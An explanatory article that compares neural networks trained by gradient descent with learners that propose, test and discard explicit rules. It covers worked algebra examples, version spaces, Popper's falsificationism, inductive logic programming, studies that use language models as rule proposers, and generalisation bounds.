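# Learning by testing explicit hypotheses and learning by adjusting weights: how each generalises, abstains and is revised

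## What is the difference between adjusting weights and testing a hypothesis?

Machine learning programs use examples to improve at a task, and they differ in how they store what they learn. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, stores it as a long list of numbers, and training changes those numbers a little at a time to reduce the network's errors. Other programs store it as explicit rules. They write down a candidate rule, check it against the data, and then keep or discard it. Philosophers of science have long described research in similar terms.

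In parameter-level learning, all of a program's behaviour comes from one set of continuous numbers, its weights, and learning consists of small changes to the weights that reduce error. In hypothesis-level learning, the program proposes explicit rules, tests them against data, and accepts or rejects each one as a whole. Neither label is a standard term. The difference may affect how far a program's predictions hold beyond its examples, what it does with an unfamiliar input, whether it can decline to answer, how much work a correction takes, and whether a person can read what it has learned. An example with three data points and some school algebra shows where the two ways of learning differ and where they are more alike than the labels suggest.

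### Two points and two rules

Suppose a learner receives pairs of numbers and has to predict the second number from the first. The first two pairs are (1, 1) and (2, 4). The rule x² fits both, and so does 3x − 2, since 3 − 2 = 1 and 6 − 2 = 4.

A hypothesis-level learner starts from a hypothesis class, the set of all rules it can express. In this example, the class contains only these two rules. The rules in the class that fit every example so far form the version space, which still contains both rules after two points.

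The learner then sees the point (3, 9). The rule 3x − 2 predicts 7, so the new point is a counterexample, an observation that contradicts a candidate's prediction. The learner deletes 3x − 2 and keeps x² unchanged as the only remaining candidate.

Before the learner sees the third point, one candidate rule gives 100 at x = 10 and the other gives 28. The two curves meet only at x = 1 and x = 2, so any third example at a new value of x would rule out at least one of them. A learner that holds both rules can detect their disagreement before it answers, which gives it a reason to abstain, that is, to answer "I don't know".

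### One gradient step

Suppose a parameter-level learner predicts with a straight line, y = wx + b, where w and b are its weights. If they start at w = 3 and b = −2, the line fits the first two points perfectly and is, in effect, the rule 3x − 2.

Mitchell (1997), in the neural-network chapter of the textbook *Machine Learning*, sets out the usual way to train such a unit. A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is, and a common choice is half the squared difference between the target and the output. At the new point the target is 9 and the output is 7, so the loss is ½ × 2² = 2. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Since it points towards steepest increase, the learner moves the weights the opposite way, by an amount that a small constant, the learning rate, controls. For this loss the calculus comes out simply:

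change in a weight = learning rate × (target − output) × the input that the weight multiplies

With a learning rate of 0.1, w becomes 3 + 0.1 × 2 × 3 = 3.6. The weight b, whose input is always 1, becomes −2 + 0.1 × 2 × 1 = −1.8. The predictions then look like this.

| x | Observed y | Line before the step (3x − 2) | Line after the step (3.6x − 1.8) | Surviving rule (x²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |
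| 2 | 4 | 4 | 5.4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | none | 28 | 34.2 | 100 |

The step fits the new point exactly and spoils both old ones. Nothing went wrong in the arithmetic. Both weights take part in every prediction, so a change that serves x = 3 also moves the output at x = 1 and x = 2. (Large networks can lose earlier learning in a related way when they train on new material.)

The fit at x = 3 is exact only because of the numbers chosen. The fraction of the gap that one step closes is the learning rate times (x² + 1), here 0.1 × 10 = 1. A rate of 0.05 would have closed half the gap and left the prediction at 8. A rate above 0.2 would have overshot so far that the error grew.

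A normal training run goes over all the points many times rather than stopping after one step. Mitchell explains that for a unit of this kind the loss, plotted against the weights, forms a bowl with a single lowest point, and that gradient descent reaches it if the learning rate is small enough. For these three points, that lowest point is the line y = 4x − 10/3, which misses the targets by 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3. Repeated training therefore repairs most of the damage to the old points but leaves an error at the new one, and it can't fit all three exactly because no straight line passes through them.

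### Which rules are available

Whether a learner can capture x² depends on its hypothesis class, the set of functions it can represent, and not on whether it adjusts weights or tests explicit rules. A learner that adjusts weights can capture x² if its hypothesis class includes that function.

With a richer formula, y = ax² + bx + c, the parameter-level learner has three weights to adjust. Suppose it starts at a = 0, b = 3 and c = −2, which is again the rule 3x − 2. The only curve of this form that passes through (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9) has weights 1, 0 and 0, and gradient descent on the three points together converges to it slowly. A learning rate of 0.1 now makes the weights diverge, and at 0.01 the learner needs roughly 25,000 steps before every weight is within 0.01 of its final value. The learner recovers x² by small continuous adjustments, without ever deleting anything.

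In the reverse case, the hypothesis-level learner is restricted to straight lines. After the first two points its version space contains one rule, 3x − 2, and the third point removes it. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, an earlier chapter of Mitchell's textbook, gives two possible causes of an empty version space. Either some of the data are wrong, or the hypothesis class cannot express the true rule. Learning theorists call a problem realisable when the true rule lies in the learner's class. With straight lines only, this problem is not realisable, and neither way of learning can solve it. The hypothesis-level learner ends with no rules, while the weight-adjusting learner ends with a line that still gives an output for every input, and the only sign of failure is that its loss stops falling before it reaches zero.

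The size of the class also matters. The hypothesis tester succeeded quickly because it was given only two hypotheses. If its class had contained every formula of the form ax² + bx + c, infinitely many would have fit the first two points, each of the form x² + k(x − 1)(x − 2). Setting k = 0 gives x², and setting k = −1 gives 3x − 2. At x = 10 these formulas predict 100 + 72k, which can be any number. The third point leaves only one of them, because the prediction at x = 3 is 9 + 2k, which differs for each k. But if the class also included cubes, infinitely many formulas would still fit all three points.

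To predict unseen cases, a learner needs some restriction or preference from outside the data, usually called a bias. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, makes this point for explicit rules, where the choice of hypothesis class supplies the bias. In the weight learner, the formula supplies it before w and b have values.

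### A word with two uses

The phrase "hypothesis-level learning" can confuse readers, because learning theory applies the word "hypothesis" to both kinds of learner. Mitchell counts every possible assignment of weights in a network as a distinct hypothesis. The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* likewise defines a class of networks that share a wiring diagram and differ only in their weights. Shalev-Shwartz's university lecture slides, *Deep Learning* (2016), start from a hypothesis class indexed by a vector of real numbers. In this vocabulary, the gradient step above went from one hypothesis, 3x − 2, to another, 3.6x − 1.8. Some people go further and argue that gradient descent is itself a form of refutation.

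Textbooks draw different distinctions within this broad usage. Mitchell separates neural networks from learners of decision trees (branching lists of yes-or-no tests) by whether their hypothesis spaces are continuous or discrete. A network's hypotheses form a continuous space with a smooth error, so there is always a slope to follow. A decision-tree learner works with discrete structures and has to organise its search in some other way, for instance from simple trees to complex ones. Poole and Mackworth group decision trees with neural networks, because both kinds of learner choose one best representation, whether a tree or a set of weights, and they separate both from learners that describe all the hypotheses consistent with the data.

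Three features of hypothesis testing provide a more useful working distinction. First, a person or program can state the rule apart from the learner that found it. Anyone given the formula x² can work out consequences that the original learner never computed. Second, a test passes or fails the rule as a whole. The example (3, 9) ruled out 3x − 2 entirely, whereas the gradient step divided the correction between the two weights, adding 0.6 to one and 0.2 to the other. Third, rejecting one rule leaves the others unchanged. Rejecting 3x − 2 did not affect x², whereas correcting the line at x = 3 changed its predictions at every value of x except one.

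These marks can be present to different degrees. A line with two weights is as easy to write down as x², so the toy learner has the first mark. The rule becomes hard to state only in a network with a great many weights. The line is still on the parameter side because of how it changes.

Real methods also mix these features. Find-S, a simple algorithm described in Mitchell's concept-learning chapter, holds one explicit rule and generalises it whenever a positive example fails to fit. Because it holds only one rule at a time, it cannot tell whether others fit equally well. Mitchell also mentions training several networks from different random starting weights and averaging their outputs as a "committee". Each member has continuous weights, but the committee keeps several rivals at once. Whether a rule is discrete, whether the right rule is available to the learner, and whether the learner keeps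 and tests rivals are separate matters. An experiment that varies all three at once cannot show which one made the difference.

### Conjecture and refutation

The philosopher of science Karl Popper gave the idea of learning by whole rules its best-known form. In *Science*, a lecture from 1953 (Popper, 1962), he disagreed with David Hume about how people come to expect regularities. Hume thought that repetition creates the expectation through habit. Popper argued that people and animals jump to a conclusion without waiting for repetition, and discard it later if observation goes against it. On this view, scientific theories are "conjectures boldly put forward for trial", and scientists make observations mostly to test them.

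Popper's main argument against Hume was logical. No two events are exactly alike, so one event can count as a repetition of another only from some point of view, and that point of view must exist before the repetition can have any effect. Popper had animals and scientists in mind rather than computer programs, but his argument fits the line learner above rather well. Each data point adjusts the learner a little, as each drop shapes Hume's stone, but the learner treats the three points as instances of one pattern only because somebody fixed the formula wx + b before any data arrived.

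Popper observed that a single statement about the orbit of Mercury can contradict Kepler's laws, but no number of such statements can prove them. In the same way, (3, 9) contradicts 3x − 2, while x² has only survived three tests. This asymmetry between refutation and proof is a matter of logic, and refutation is less certain in practice. Popper conceded that no observation is completely safe, and gave the example of anatomists before William Harvey, most of whom saw in the heart what they expected to see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes that he never took one conflicting result to be enough, in practice, to overthrow a theory. But a program that deletes rules mechanically would act on a single error. If someone miscopied the third point as (3, 7), it would discard x² and keep 3x − 2.

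Waiting for a refutation can fail even when the data contain no errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002, revised June 2026) discusses which methods are sure to settle on the right answer eventually. The Popperian method works for "all ravens are black". An inquirer asserts the claim after seeing the first black raven and drops it only if a raven of another colour turns up, so they never give it up if it is true. The method can fail when the choice is between "all but finitely many swans are white" and "all but finitely many swans are black". Any finite run of observations is consistent with both claims, since the swans that don't fit can always count as the exceptions, and an inquirer who waits for a refutation may hold the wrong belief for ever. An inquirer who instead follows the balance of the evidence, switching whenever more than, say, 70% of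 the swans seen so far have the other colour, will eventually settle on the right answer.

### Version spaces

Computer scientists turned elimination into an algorithm in the 1970s. In *Version Spaces*, Mitchell (1977) described a method that represents all the rules consistent with the data so far and, after each new case, removes those that conflict with it. He discussed the method in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules about chemical spectroscopy.

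The textbook example of the method is learning to predict the days on which a man called Aldo enjoys his water sport. Six attributes, including sky, temperature and wind, describe each day, giving 96 possible combinations. A rule is a list of requirements, such as "sunny, with strong wind, and any values for the other attributes". There are 973 rules that differ in meaning. After four example days, three good and one bad, six rules remain.

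The simplest procedure lists every rule and removes those that fail, which is impractical when the class is large. Mitchell's candidate-elimination algorithm stores only the most general and the most specific surviving rules, because every other survivor lies between them. With either procedure, the learner can compare the predictions of all the surviving rules. All six rules agree about some new days, and the learner can then predict as confidently as if only one rule remained. For a sunny, warm day with normal humidity, light wind, warm water and an unchanged forecast, three rules predict enjoyment and three do not. Asking about that day is useful because either answer eliminates half the rules. If there were always a question that split the remaining rules evenly, ten questions would be enough to find one rule among 973.

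One mislabelled day immediately removes the true rule from the version space, and the error shows up only later, if at all, when the version space becomes empty. Mitchell gives poor performance on noisy data as one reason these algorithms have had limited practical use.

### When learning changes what a program knows

Dietterich (1986), in *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, asked when a program's learning changes what it knows. The question builds on the AI researcher Allen Newell's proposal to describe a program by the goals and knowledge that make its behaviour rational, and to ignore how it works inside. In this idealised description, a program that knows some facts also counts as knowing everything that follows from them.

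Dietterich found that well-known learning programs differed in whether their knowledge grew and whether deduction could account for the growth. LEX solved integration problems and acquired heuristics that made it faster. It had every integration operator from the start, and speed does not count at the knowledge level, so LEX learned nothing at that level. The database program MRS already held the rule that all men are mortal, so once somebody told it that Homer was a man, it could answer that Homer was mortal. Its knowledge grew by plain deduction. AQ11 derived rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases from 290 examples. The rules did not follow logically from the examples, so Dietterich concluded that no description in terms of deduction could predict them unless it credited the program with convenient prior knowledge about soybeans.

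There is one exception, which includes the case of x² and 3x − 2. If the class of rules is finite, one can write the program's starting knowledge as a long "either … or …" statement, and each example then rules out alternatives by logic alone. Dietterich illustrates this with a program that learns which objects are pretty. Suppose that either all big or red things are pretty, or all big or black things are. A small black circle that is not pretty rules out the second alternative, leaving the first. Likewise, x² follows deductively from "the rule is x² or 3x − 2" and the point (3, 9), but whoever drew up that list of rules had already gone beyond the data.

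Dietterich's definition of a gain in knowledge also separates the two learners in the worked example. It requires the later description of what a learner knows to settle everything the earlier one settled, and at least one thing more. The hypothesis tester meets this requirement, because the value at x = 10 could have been 100 or 28 before the third point and was settled as 100 afterwards. If every value on its line counts as knowledge, the weight learner had an answer for x = 10 all along, first 28 and then 34.2. It replaced one complete set of answers with another and settled no open question, so on this strict reading its knowledge did not grow. That verdict depends on what an observer ascribes to the program, and Dietterich acknowledges a good deal of latitude in this. An observer who credited the weight learner only with the examples it had seen, and treated its other outputs as guesses,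 would count (3, 9) as new knowledge.

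## How does a machine propose, test and reject explicit rules?

The learner that chose between x² and 3x − 2 was given both rules. Most programs that test rules have to generate the candidates themselves, and there are usually far too many to try one by one. Such a program has a proposer, which generates candidate rules, and a verifier, which runs each candidate against the recorded data and reports the mismatches. In inductive logic programming, the proposer is a systematic search through the rules that a small formal language can express. Since 2023, researchers have also used language models as proposers.

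### Learning from failed rules

Inductive logic programming is a branch of machine learning in which the examples, the background knowledge and the learned rules are all statements in logic. Cropper and Morel (2020), in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, described one such system, Popper, named after the philosopher. Popper repeatedly generates a program, which is one or more logical rules, and tests it on the examples. If the program fails, Popper turns the failure into constraints that remove other programs from the search.

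Suppose Popper has to learn what "the second element of a list" means. The user supplies two positive examples: the second element of c-a-t is a, and the second element of g-o is o. There is one negative example: the second element of d-o-g is not d. The user also lists the relations that rules may mention:

- head(A,B): B is the first item of list A
- tail(A,C): C is list A without its first item
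- reverse(A,C): C is list A backwards
- vowel(B): B is a vowel

Popper tries short programs first, and one of the shortest is "second(A,B) if head(A,B)", which means "B is the second element of A if B is the head of A". For c-a-t the program returns c, so it misses a positive example. For d-o-g it returns d, so it also accepts the negative example.

Each of these errors lets Popper rule out a different group of programs. Adding a condition to a rule makes it more specific, so it can't accept any case the original rejected. "The first item, if it is a vowel" must also get c-a-t wrong, and Popper deletes it and every other specialised version without testing them. Adding an alternative makes a program more general, so it still accepts everything the original accepted. "The first item or the last item" must still accept d for d-o-g, so Popper deletes it and every other generalised version.

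Suppose the next candidate is "the last item". It gets g-o right and c-a-t wrong, and it does not accept d for d-o-g. It is too specific but not too general, so Popper rules out only its specialised versions. Popper then reaches "second(A,B) if tail(A,C) and head(C,B)", which drops the first item and takes the head of what remains. This program passes all three examples, so Popper returns it.

| Conditions | In words | What happens |
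|---|---|---|
| head(A,B) | first item | tested, fails in both directions |
| head(A,B), vowel(B) | first item, if a vowel | deleted untested |
| head(A,B); or reverse(A,C), head(C,B) | first or last item | deleted untested |
| reverse(A,C), head(C,B) | last item | tested, misses c-a-t |
| reverse(A,C), head(C,B), vowel(B) | last item, if a vowel | deleted untested |
| tail(A,C), head(C,B) | second item | tested, fits everything, returned |
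| tail(A,C), head(C,B); or reverse(A,C), head(C,B) | second or last item | fits everything, never reached |

The rule in the last row, "the second or last item", agrees with all three examples, and no failure has ruled it out. Popper selects the correct program only because it is shorter. A further negative example (g is not the second element of d-o-g) would rule out the longer one.

### What a failure can safely rule out

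Cropper and Morel prove that these deletions never remove a program that fits all the examples. Popper chooses what to delete by comparing the form of the rules. One rule counts as more general than another if, after some renaming of variables, all of its conditions appear in the other. A computer can always check this, whereas no algorithm can decide in general whether one rule logically implies another. Because the comparison misses some implications, Popper tests a few candidates that were bound to fail.

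The program "B is the head of A" also explained none of the positive examples. Such a rule adds nothing to a larger program, so Popper also deletes programs that contain it or a specialised version of it. This can remove programs that fit the examples. For instance, "the first item if it is a vowel, or else the second item" agrees with all three examples, but deleting it does no harm because "the second item" also agrees with them and is shorter. Recursive programs, whose rules call on one another, are an exception. For example, a program can define the last element of a list as the only item if the list has one item, and otherwise as the last element of the tail. If every example list is longer than one item, the first rule explains none of the examples by itself, but the second rule can't work without it.

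With these precautions, Popper always returns the smallest program that fits, provided that one exists in its hypothesis class and every candidate finishes running. *Learning logic programs by explaining their failures* (2021) notes that trying programs in order of size also makes the pruning stronger. A rule with one condition has many specialised versions, and a single failure can remove them all.

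The guarantee depends on clean data. As with version spaces, a single mislabelled example could make the original version of Popper reject the correct program, and Popper would then also rule out that program's generalisations or specialisations.

### The cost of searching without a gradient

The straight-line learner used a single error to calculate which way and how far to move each weight. A rule learner can't do this, because it can't change "head" into "tail" by a tenth and see whether the error shrinks. Popper can use a failure to exclude programs, but not to identify the right one, so how much computation the search takes depends heavily on how many programs there are.

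Cropper and Morel give a formula for the largest possible number, and a small case shows how it behaves. Take only head, tail and reverse, and allow three variables. Each relation can take its two variables in 3 × 3 = 9 ways, which makes 27 possible conditions. There are also 9 ways to fill in the variables of second(A,B) itself. The number of rules with at most m conditions is then

9 × [C(27,1) + C(27,2) + … + C(27,m)]

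where C(27,k) is the number of ways to choose k conditions out of 27.

| Conditions allowed | Possible rules |
|---|---|
| 1 | 243 |
| 2 | 3,402 |
| 3 | 29,727 |
| 4 | 187,677 |
| 5 | 914,247 |

Many of these rules are duplicates with the variables renamed, and Popper has ways to skip them. But the number of possible rules grows roughly exponentially with rule length, and faster in practice because longer rules usually need more variables. A program may also contain several rules, and there are already about 5.8 million possible programs with at most two rules of at most two conditions each. Cropper and Morel tested Popper on spaces of up to roughly 10¹⁶ rules. They found that its learned constraints drastically improved performance over a version that deleted only the failed program each time.

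### Removing rules before the search

Some rules are useless whatever the examples are. *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)* (Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna, 2026) introduces Shrinker, a system that finds such rules from the background knowledge alone. The paper's illustration has eight relations about lists and numbers, and limits each rule to four literals (the conditions plus the conclusion) and four variables. Even these limits allow at least 3,183,545 rules. Since a program can be any set of rules, there are at least 2 to the power 3,183,545 programs, a number with nearly a million digits.

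Shrinker looks for four kinds of pointless rule. A rule may be impossible to satisfy, such as one that requires a number to be both odd and even. It may contain a condition that another one implies, as when it requires a number to be both odd and an integer. It may give the same item two names, as when B and C are both the head of A. Or it may include a condition that always holds, such as "A has some length". Deleting every program that contains such a rule does not remove the best programs.

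Cropper and colleagues gave Shrinker ten seconds before each of 419 learning tasks and then ran Popper. Learning became significantly faster on 178 tasks, by 20 minutes on average, and slower on 18, by about a second. In a separate run with a longer time limit, the learning time for one task about the rules of a game fell from ten hours to 33 seconds. Accuracy rose on 15 tasks and fell on 24. It fell mainly because Popper does not allow a variable to appear twice in one condition, so it could not write the shorter equivalent of some deleted rules.

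The method treats any fact missing from the background knowledge as false. If that knowledge is incomplete, a pattern that holds in it only by coincidence can be mistaken for a general law, and Shrinker may delete the true rule before the learner sees any examples.

### A language model as the proposer

A language model can skip most of this search by writing down a few rules that seem plausible for the examples it is given, instead of enumerating candidates. This combines the two ways of learning. Gradient descent has already shaped the model's weights, which stay fixed while the system proposes, tests and discards rules written as text.

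*Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's model GPT-4 to propose rules and write programs to test them. The main test was 100 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out how each input grid becomes its output. GPT-4 first wrote 64 candidate rules in ordinary English, then condensed them into eight and wrote eight Python programs for each. The system ran every program on the example pairs. If no program got every example right, the system gave GPT-4 the error messages and wrong outputs, and GPT-4 revised its programs, for up to three rounds. If every program still failed, the system used the one that had passed the most examples.

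| How GPT-4 reached its answer | Puzzles solved (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Predicted the output grid directly | 17 |
| Used a rule in words, with no program | 19 |
| Wrote 64 programs, with no rule in words | 23 |
| Wrote rules, condensed them, then wrote programs | 30 |
| Wrote programs for a rule that a person picked from its 64 | 33 |
| Wrote programs for a rule that a person wrote | 45 |

Both stages helped, though words without programs added almost nothing and programs without words added a little. When GPT-4 applied a rule stated only in words, it solved 19 puzzles, whether the rule was its own or a person's (second row). With the same human-written rules, it solved 45 after turning them into programs. Revision after failed runs added another six or seven solved puzzles in each version of the full method.

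GPT-4's proposals also limited how many puzzles could be solved. Human annotators found a correct rule among its 64 candidates for only 49 of the 100 puzzles, and 33 of those rules led to a correct program. Testing programs on the example pairs was more reliable, since those that passed every pair almost always got the test grid right. An older hand-built search program with no language model solved 43 of the same puzzles, more than any fully automatic version of Hypothesis Search.

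### Propose, select, refine

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, studied a similar loop, which they call iterative hypothesis refinement. GPT-4 proposes one or more rules. A symbolic interpreter, such as a Python interpreter or a grammar parser, applies each rule to the known examples, and the system selects the rule that gets the most right. GPT-4 then receives the examples this rule got wrong and proposes again.

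They used four sets of tasks. In ACRE, the solver works out which objects set off a machine. In MiniSCAN, it translates commands written in made-up words, given 14 examples. In List Functions, it works out a hidden operation on lists of numbers. MiniARC is a version of ARC on five-by-five grids. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which each method got every new example right.

| Method | ACRE | MiniSCAN | List Functions | MiniARC |
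|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 28.0 | 0.0 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| Refinement with GPT-4 as its own checker | 32.0 | 0.0 | 52.0 | 9.2 |
| Interpreter, 1 rule, 1 round | 45.0 | 46.0 | 42.4 | 3.8 |
| Interpreter, 5 rules, 1 round | 48.0 | 70.0 | 52.4 | 9.2 |
| Interpreter, 1 rule, up to 3 rounds | 47.0 | 95.0 | 52.8 | 6.9 |
| Interpreter, 5 rules, up to 3 rounds | 59.0 | 85.0 | 61.2 | 14.6 |

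Direct prediction scored zero on MiniSCAN because GPT-4 never completed a whole task, although it got 62% of the individual answers right. This suggests that it was not following one rule throughout. On MiniARC, by contrast, direct prediction did better than the best refinement setting, with 33% of individual answers right against 19%, perhaps because matching patterns helps more than stating rules on some of those puzzles.

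Proposing more candidate rules did not always improve results. Over three rounds on MiniSCAN, proposing five rules per round did worse than proposing one. Qiu and colleagues suspect overfitting, since the system selects rules only by their score on the known examples.

GPT-4 also revised its rules differently from Popper, which drops a failed program for good. It tended to keep its first idea and add an exception. In one case, its first rule removed the number 2 from a list, and the next version removed 6 if there was one and otherwise removed 2. Such patches rarely lead to the right rule if the first idea was entirely wrong. Performance on List Functions dropped substantially when one of the eight examples was wrong, and it dropped by more than people's did. A drop is unsurprising, because this kind of loop keeps marking a correct rule as failed.

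### Writing a rule and following it

Qiu and colleagues called GPT-4 a "phenomenal" proposer of hypotheses, but they found it much worse at applying them. They asked GPT-4, in place of the interpreter, to apply the rules it had written to new inputs. Scores fell on all the datasets. On MiniSCAN, where applying a rule takes many nested steps, the share of completed tasks dropped from more than 80% to almost zero.

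A separate interpreter helps partly because it applies the rule without error and in the same way to every input. It also makes failures easier to diagnose. The interpreter has no access to the original examples, so the rule must be complete, and a wrong output means that the rule is wrong or that the model mistranslated it into code. When the language model does the checking, a wrong output may instead mean that the model misapplied a correct rule, and the proposer may then try to fix a rule that wasn't broken.

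How well models apply rules depends on the rule. Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024), in *An Incomplete Loop*, gave GPT-4-turbo five points from a straight-line function and asked for the value at a sixth. It was right 30% of the time, and 96% of the time when they also gave it the true formula, so it could usually apply a rule with one multiplication and one addition. Models also did better on this task with rules they had worked out themselves than with examples alone. Such rules mostly didn't help with translation to and from Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, where the models proposed wrong vocabulary and grammar and then relied on it.

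### What newer models do

These results come from models now two or three years old. Later studies still find a gap between getting answers right and handling rules, but in a different place.

In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash, in a text adventure game. A guardian's class and role determine which weapon will defeat it, or which extra steps the hero must take. The model has to infer the rule from accounts of earlier quests, which always contain enough information to do so, and then complete the whole quest within a limited number of attempts. On average, people beat the strongest model by 13% on efficient success and by 30% on stating the rule, although only seven people took part. The best models came close to people on some of the weapon tasks. Having to carry out a sequence of actions made the task harder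 for the models, beyond the difficulty of finding the rule.

Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, found that the weakness lay in proposing rules. They showed four open models, each with between 24 and 72 billion weights, 100 or 200 labelled cases. Each case had seven or eight attributes, and a hidden rule used at most four of them. The models' direct predictions on new cases were 67% to 83% accurate. The researchers also asked each model to state the rule, but when they executed the stated rules, these were only 50% to 63% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. The models had included nearly every attribute, relevant or not, and never named exactly the right set. The examples were enough to identify the rule, because the researchers had checked that only one rule fitted them. When given the true rule, the models applied it far more accurately.

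The two set-ups differ, which may be why this result looks like the reverse of the 2023 finding. GPT-4 did best when it made several attempts and an interpreter rejected the bad ones. The four open models each stated one rule from a long list of cases, and no outside program checked it. A model can also learn to state rules through ordinary weight adjustment. After fine-tuning on stating rules and making predictions together, a much smaller model recovered 97% of the hidden rules, up from none, and the accuracy of its direct predictions rose from 64% to 98%.

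Explicit rules may even do harm where no code can run. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) covers language puzzles in which a solver infers a transformation from a few word pairs. A model often did worse when asked to state its rule and repeatedly improve it than when asked only for the answer. The paper attributes this to small but necessary details being lost when the rule is summarised in words, and more being lost with each revision. Its own method passes a more structured rule to a separate model, which applies the rule but played no part in finding it.

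*Intercepting the Kangaroo* (2026) combines the two families of algorithm. A fixed script learns the words of an invented language by elimination, but its hypothesis class contains only simple combinations of features. One word means that the present scene has more objects than the one before, which no rule in that class can express. In all 30 runs, the script left this word unresolved rather than settling on a wrong meaning. A language model can propose rules from outside the class, and the script still decides which to accept. The model showed its real ability only when the prompt let it reason before giving its final list of rules.

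None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so they cannot show how wide the gap is at the frontier.

### Do the proposals come from the data?

A user can inspect Popper's preferences, which consist of the relations the user listed and a bias toward short programs. A language model's preferences are in its weights, and it may propose a rule because the examples suggest it or because its training data contained something similar.

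Liu, Yu and He (2024), in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, tried to separate the effect of a model's prior knowledge from that of the examples it is given. They asked models for rules that would identify, among other things, genuine hotel reviews, funny Reddit posts and chest X-rays with pneumonia. Some prompts included labelled examples, and others only described the task. With GPT-4o, the best of five rules averaged 68.56% accuracy with examples and 68.62% without. Swapping the labels, so that genuine reviews were marked as fake and fake ones as genuine, usually changed accuracy by less than three percentage points. In a smaller test, the researchers asked for a description of positive reviews but included negative ones among the examples. The model consistently avoided citing the negative reviews in support of its rule, even when they made up five of the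 six examples.

So for familiar subjects, the proposals came mostly from the model's prior assumptions. This can't be true of every task, because GPT-4 proposed good rules for MiniSCAN's made-up words, whose meanings nobody could guess from general knowledge. But prior assumptions still had some effect there. Qiu and colleagues found that GPT-4 did worse when the translations were nonsense words too, instead of English colour names, though the grammar was the same.

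Examples can still help after a rule has been proposed. In the 2024 study, ranking rules by their accuracy on labelled data and asking for better ones raised the average for the best rule to about 70%, whether or not the proposer had seen any examples. The test with swapped labels didn't include this step. A verifier would have exposed the problem immediately, because a rule that matches 68% of the genuine labels matches only 32% of the swapped ones. It could have rejected the model's preferred rule, but it could not have supplied a better one. A rule that the model never proposes is effectively outside the hypothesis class, and this was true of the correct rule on 51 of the 100 ARC puzzles.

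## Do explicit rules generalise better from few examples?

GPT-4 solved more ARC puzzles when it wrote rules and ran them as programs than when it predicted the answers directly. This suggests that explicit rules generalise better, at least when there are few examples. Learning theory gives a reason to expect this, but the reason depends more on how short a rule is than on whether it is explicit.

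### Why a small class of rules is safer

A rule that is wrong on 5% of all cases has a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of getting all of 100 randomly chosen examples right. But if the hypothesis class contains a million such rules, about 6,000 of them will get all 100 right by luck, and they can't be distinguished from a good rule on those examples.

The general version takes three steps. Let |H| be the number of rules in the class, m the number of examples, and ε the error rate above which a rule counts as bad. A bad rule fits all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is never more than e^(−εm). The chance that at least one bad rule survives is then at most |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to a small risk δ and solving for ε gives a standard bound:

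error ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m

With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class that fits all m examples has a true error rate no higher than this.

If each rule takes 20 bits to specify, the class has 2²⁰ members, about a million, and ln|H| is 13.9. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is (13.9 + 3.0)/1,000, or about 1.7%. A network with a million weights of 16 bits each has 2 to the power 16 million possible settings. The same calculation gives a bound of about 11,090, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 1. Bringing the network's bound down to 1.7% would take about 660 million examples.

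| Hypothesis class | Bits per rule | Bound on error, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Logical rules specified by 20 bits | 20 | 0.017 |
| Straight lines with two 10-bit weights | 20 | 0.017 |
| Programs of 100 characters, 8 bits each | 800 | 0.56 |
| Programs of 200 characters, 8 bits each | 1,600 | 1.11 (no information) |
| Networks with a million 16-bit weights | 16,000,000 | 11,090 (no information) |

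The bound depends only on the number of rules, so it is the same whether the learner found its rule by deleting candidates or by adjusting weights. A straight line that fits every example gets the same guarantee as a 20-bit logical rule, while an explicit program of 200 characters gets none. The guarantee is therefore stronger for small classes, and explicit rules benefit only when they are written in a restrictive language.

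The theorem applies only to rules that fit every example. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) derives a version for rules that make some mistakes, but its guarantee improves only with the square root of the number of examples. For the 20-bit class and 1,000 examples, true error could exceed the error on the examples by about nine percentage points. Both versions assume that the examples and later test cases are drawn independently from the same source, so neither covers inputs unlike the training data.

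The bound is weakest when there are few examples. With five examples and δ = 0.05, it gives no information about any class of more than seven rules. So if explicit rules do well on puzzles with a handful of examples, this theorem can't fully explain why.

### Why large networks generalise anyway

Networks with millions of weights often predict new cases well, even though counting their possible settings gives no assurance that they will. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a well-known experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained deep networks on real inputs with randomly assigned labels. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly and necessarily scored at chance on new cases. Networks of this kind generalise well when the labels are genuine. They can represent the same set of functions in both cases, so the size of that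 set can't account for the difference.

One reply is to favour some functions in the class over others before seeing the data. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) gives a bound that does this by replacing ln|H|, where |H| is the number of functions in the class, with ln(1/P(h)). P(h) is the prior weight given to the function h, and the prior weights add up to at most 1. If they favour functions with short descriptions, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C for a network that compresses to C bits, however many bits its parameters take up uncompressed.

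Suppose a network with a million weights learns from 60,000 examples and is then compressed to 5,000 bits. With δ = 0.05, the formula limits the compressed network's true error to at most 17 percentage points above its training error. The formula gives no information if the network isn't compressed, or if it is compressed but learned from only 1,000 examples.

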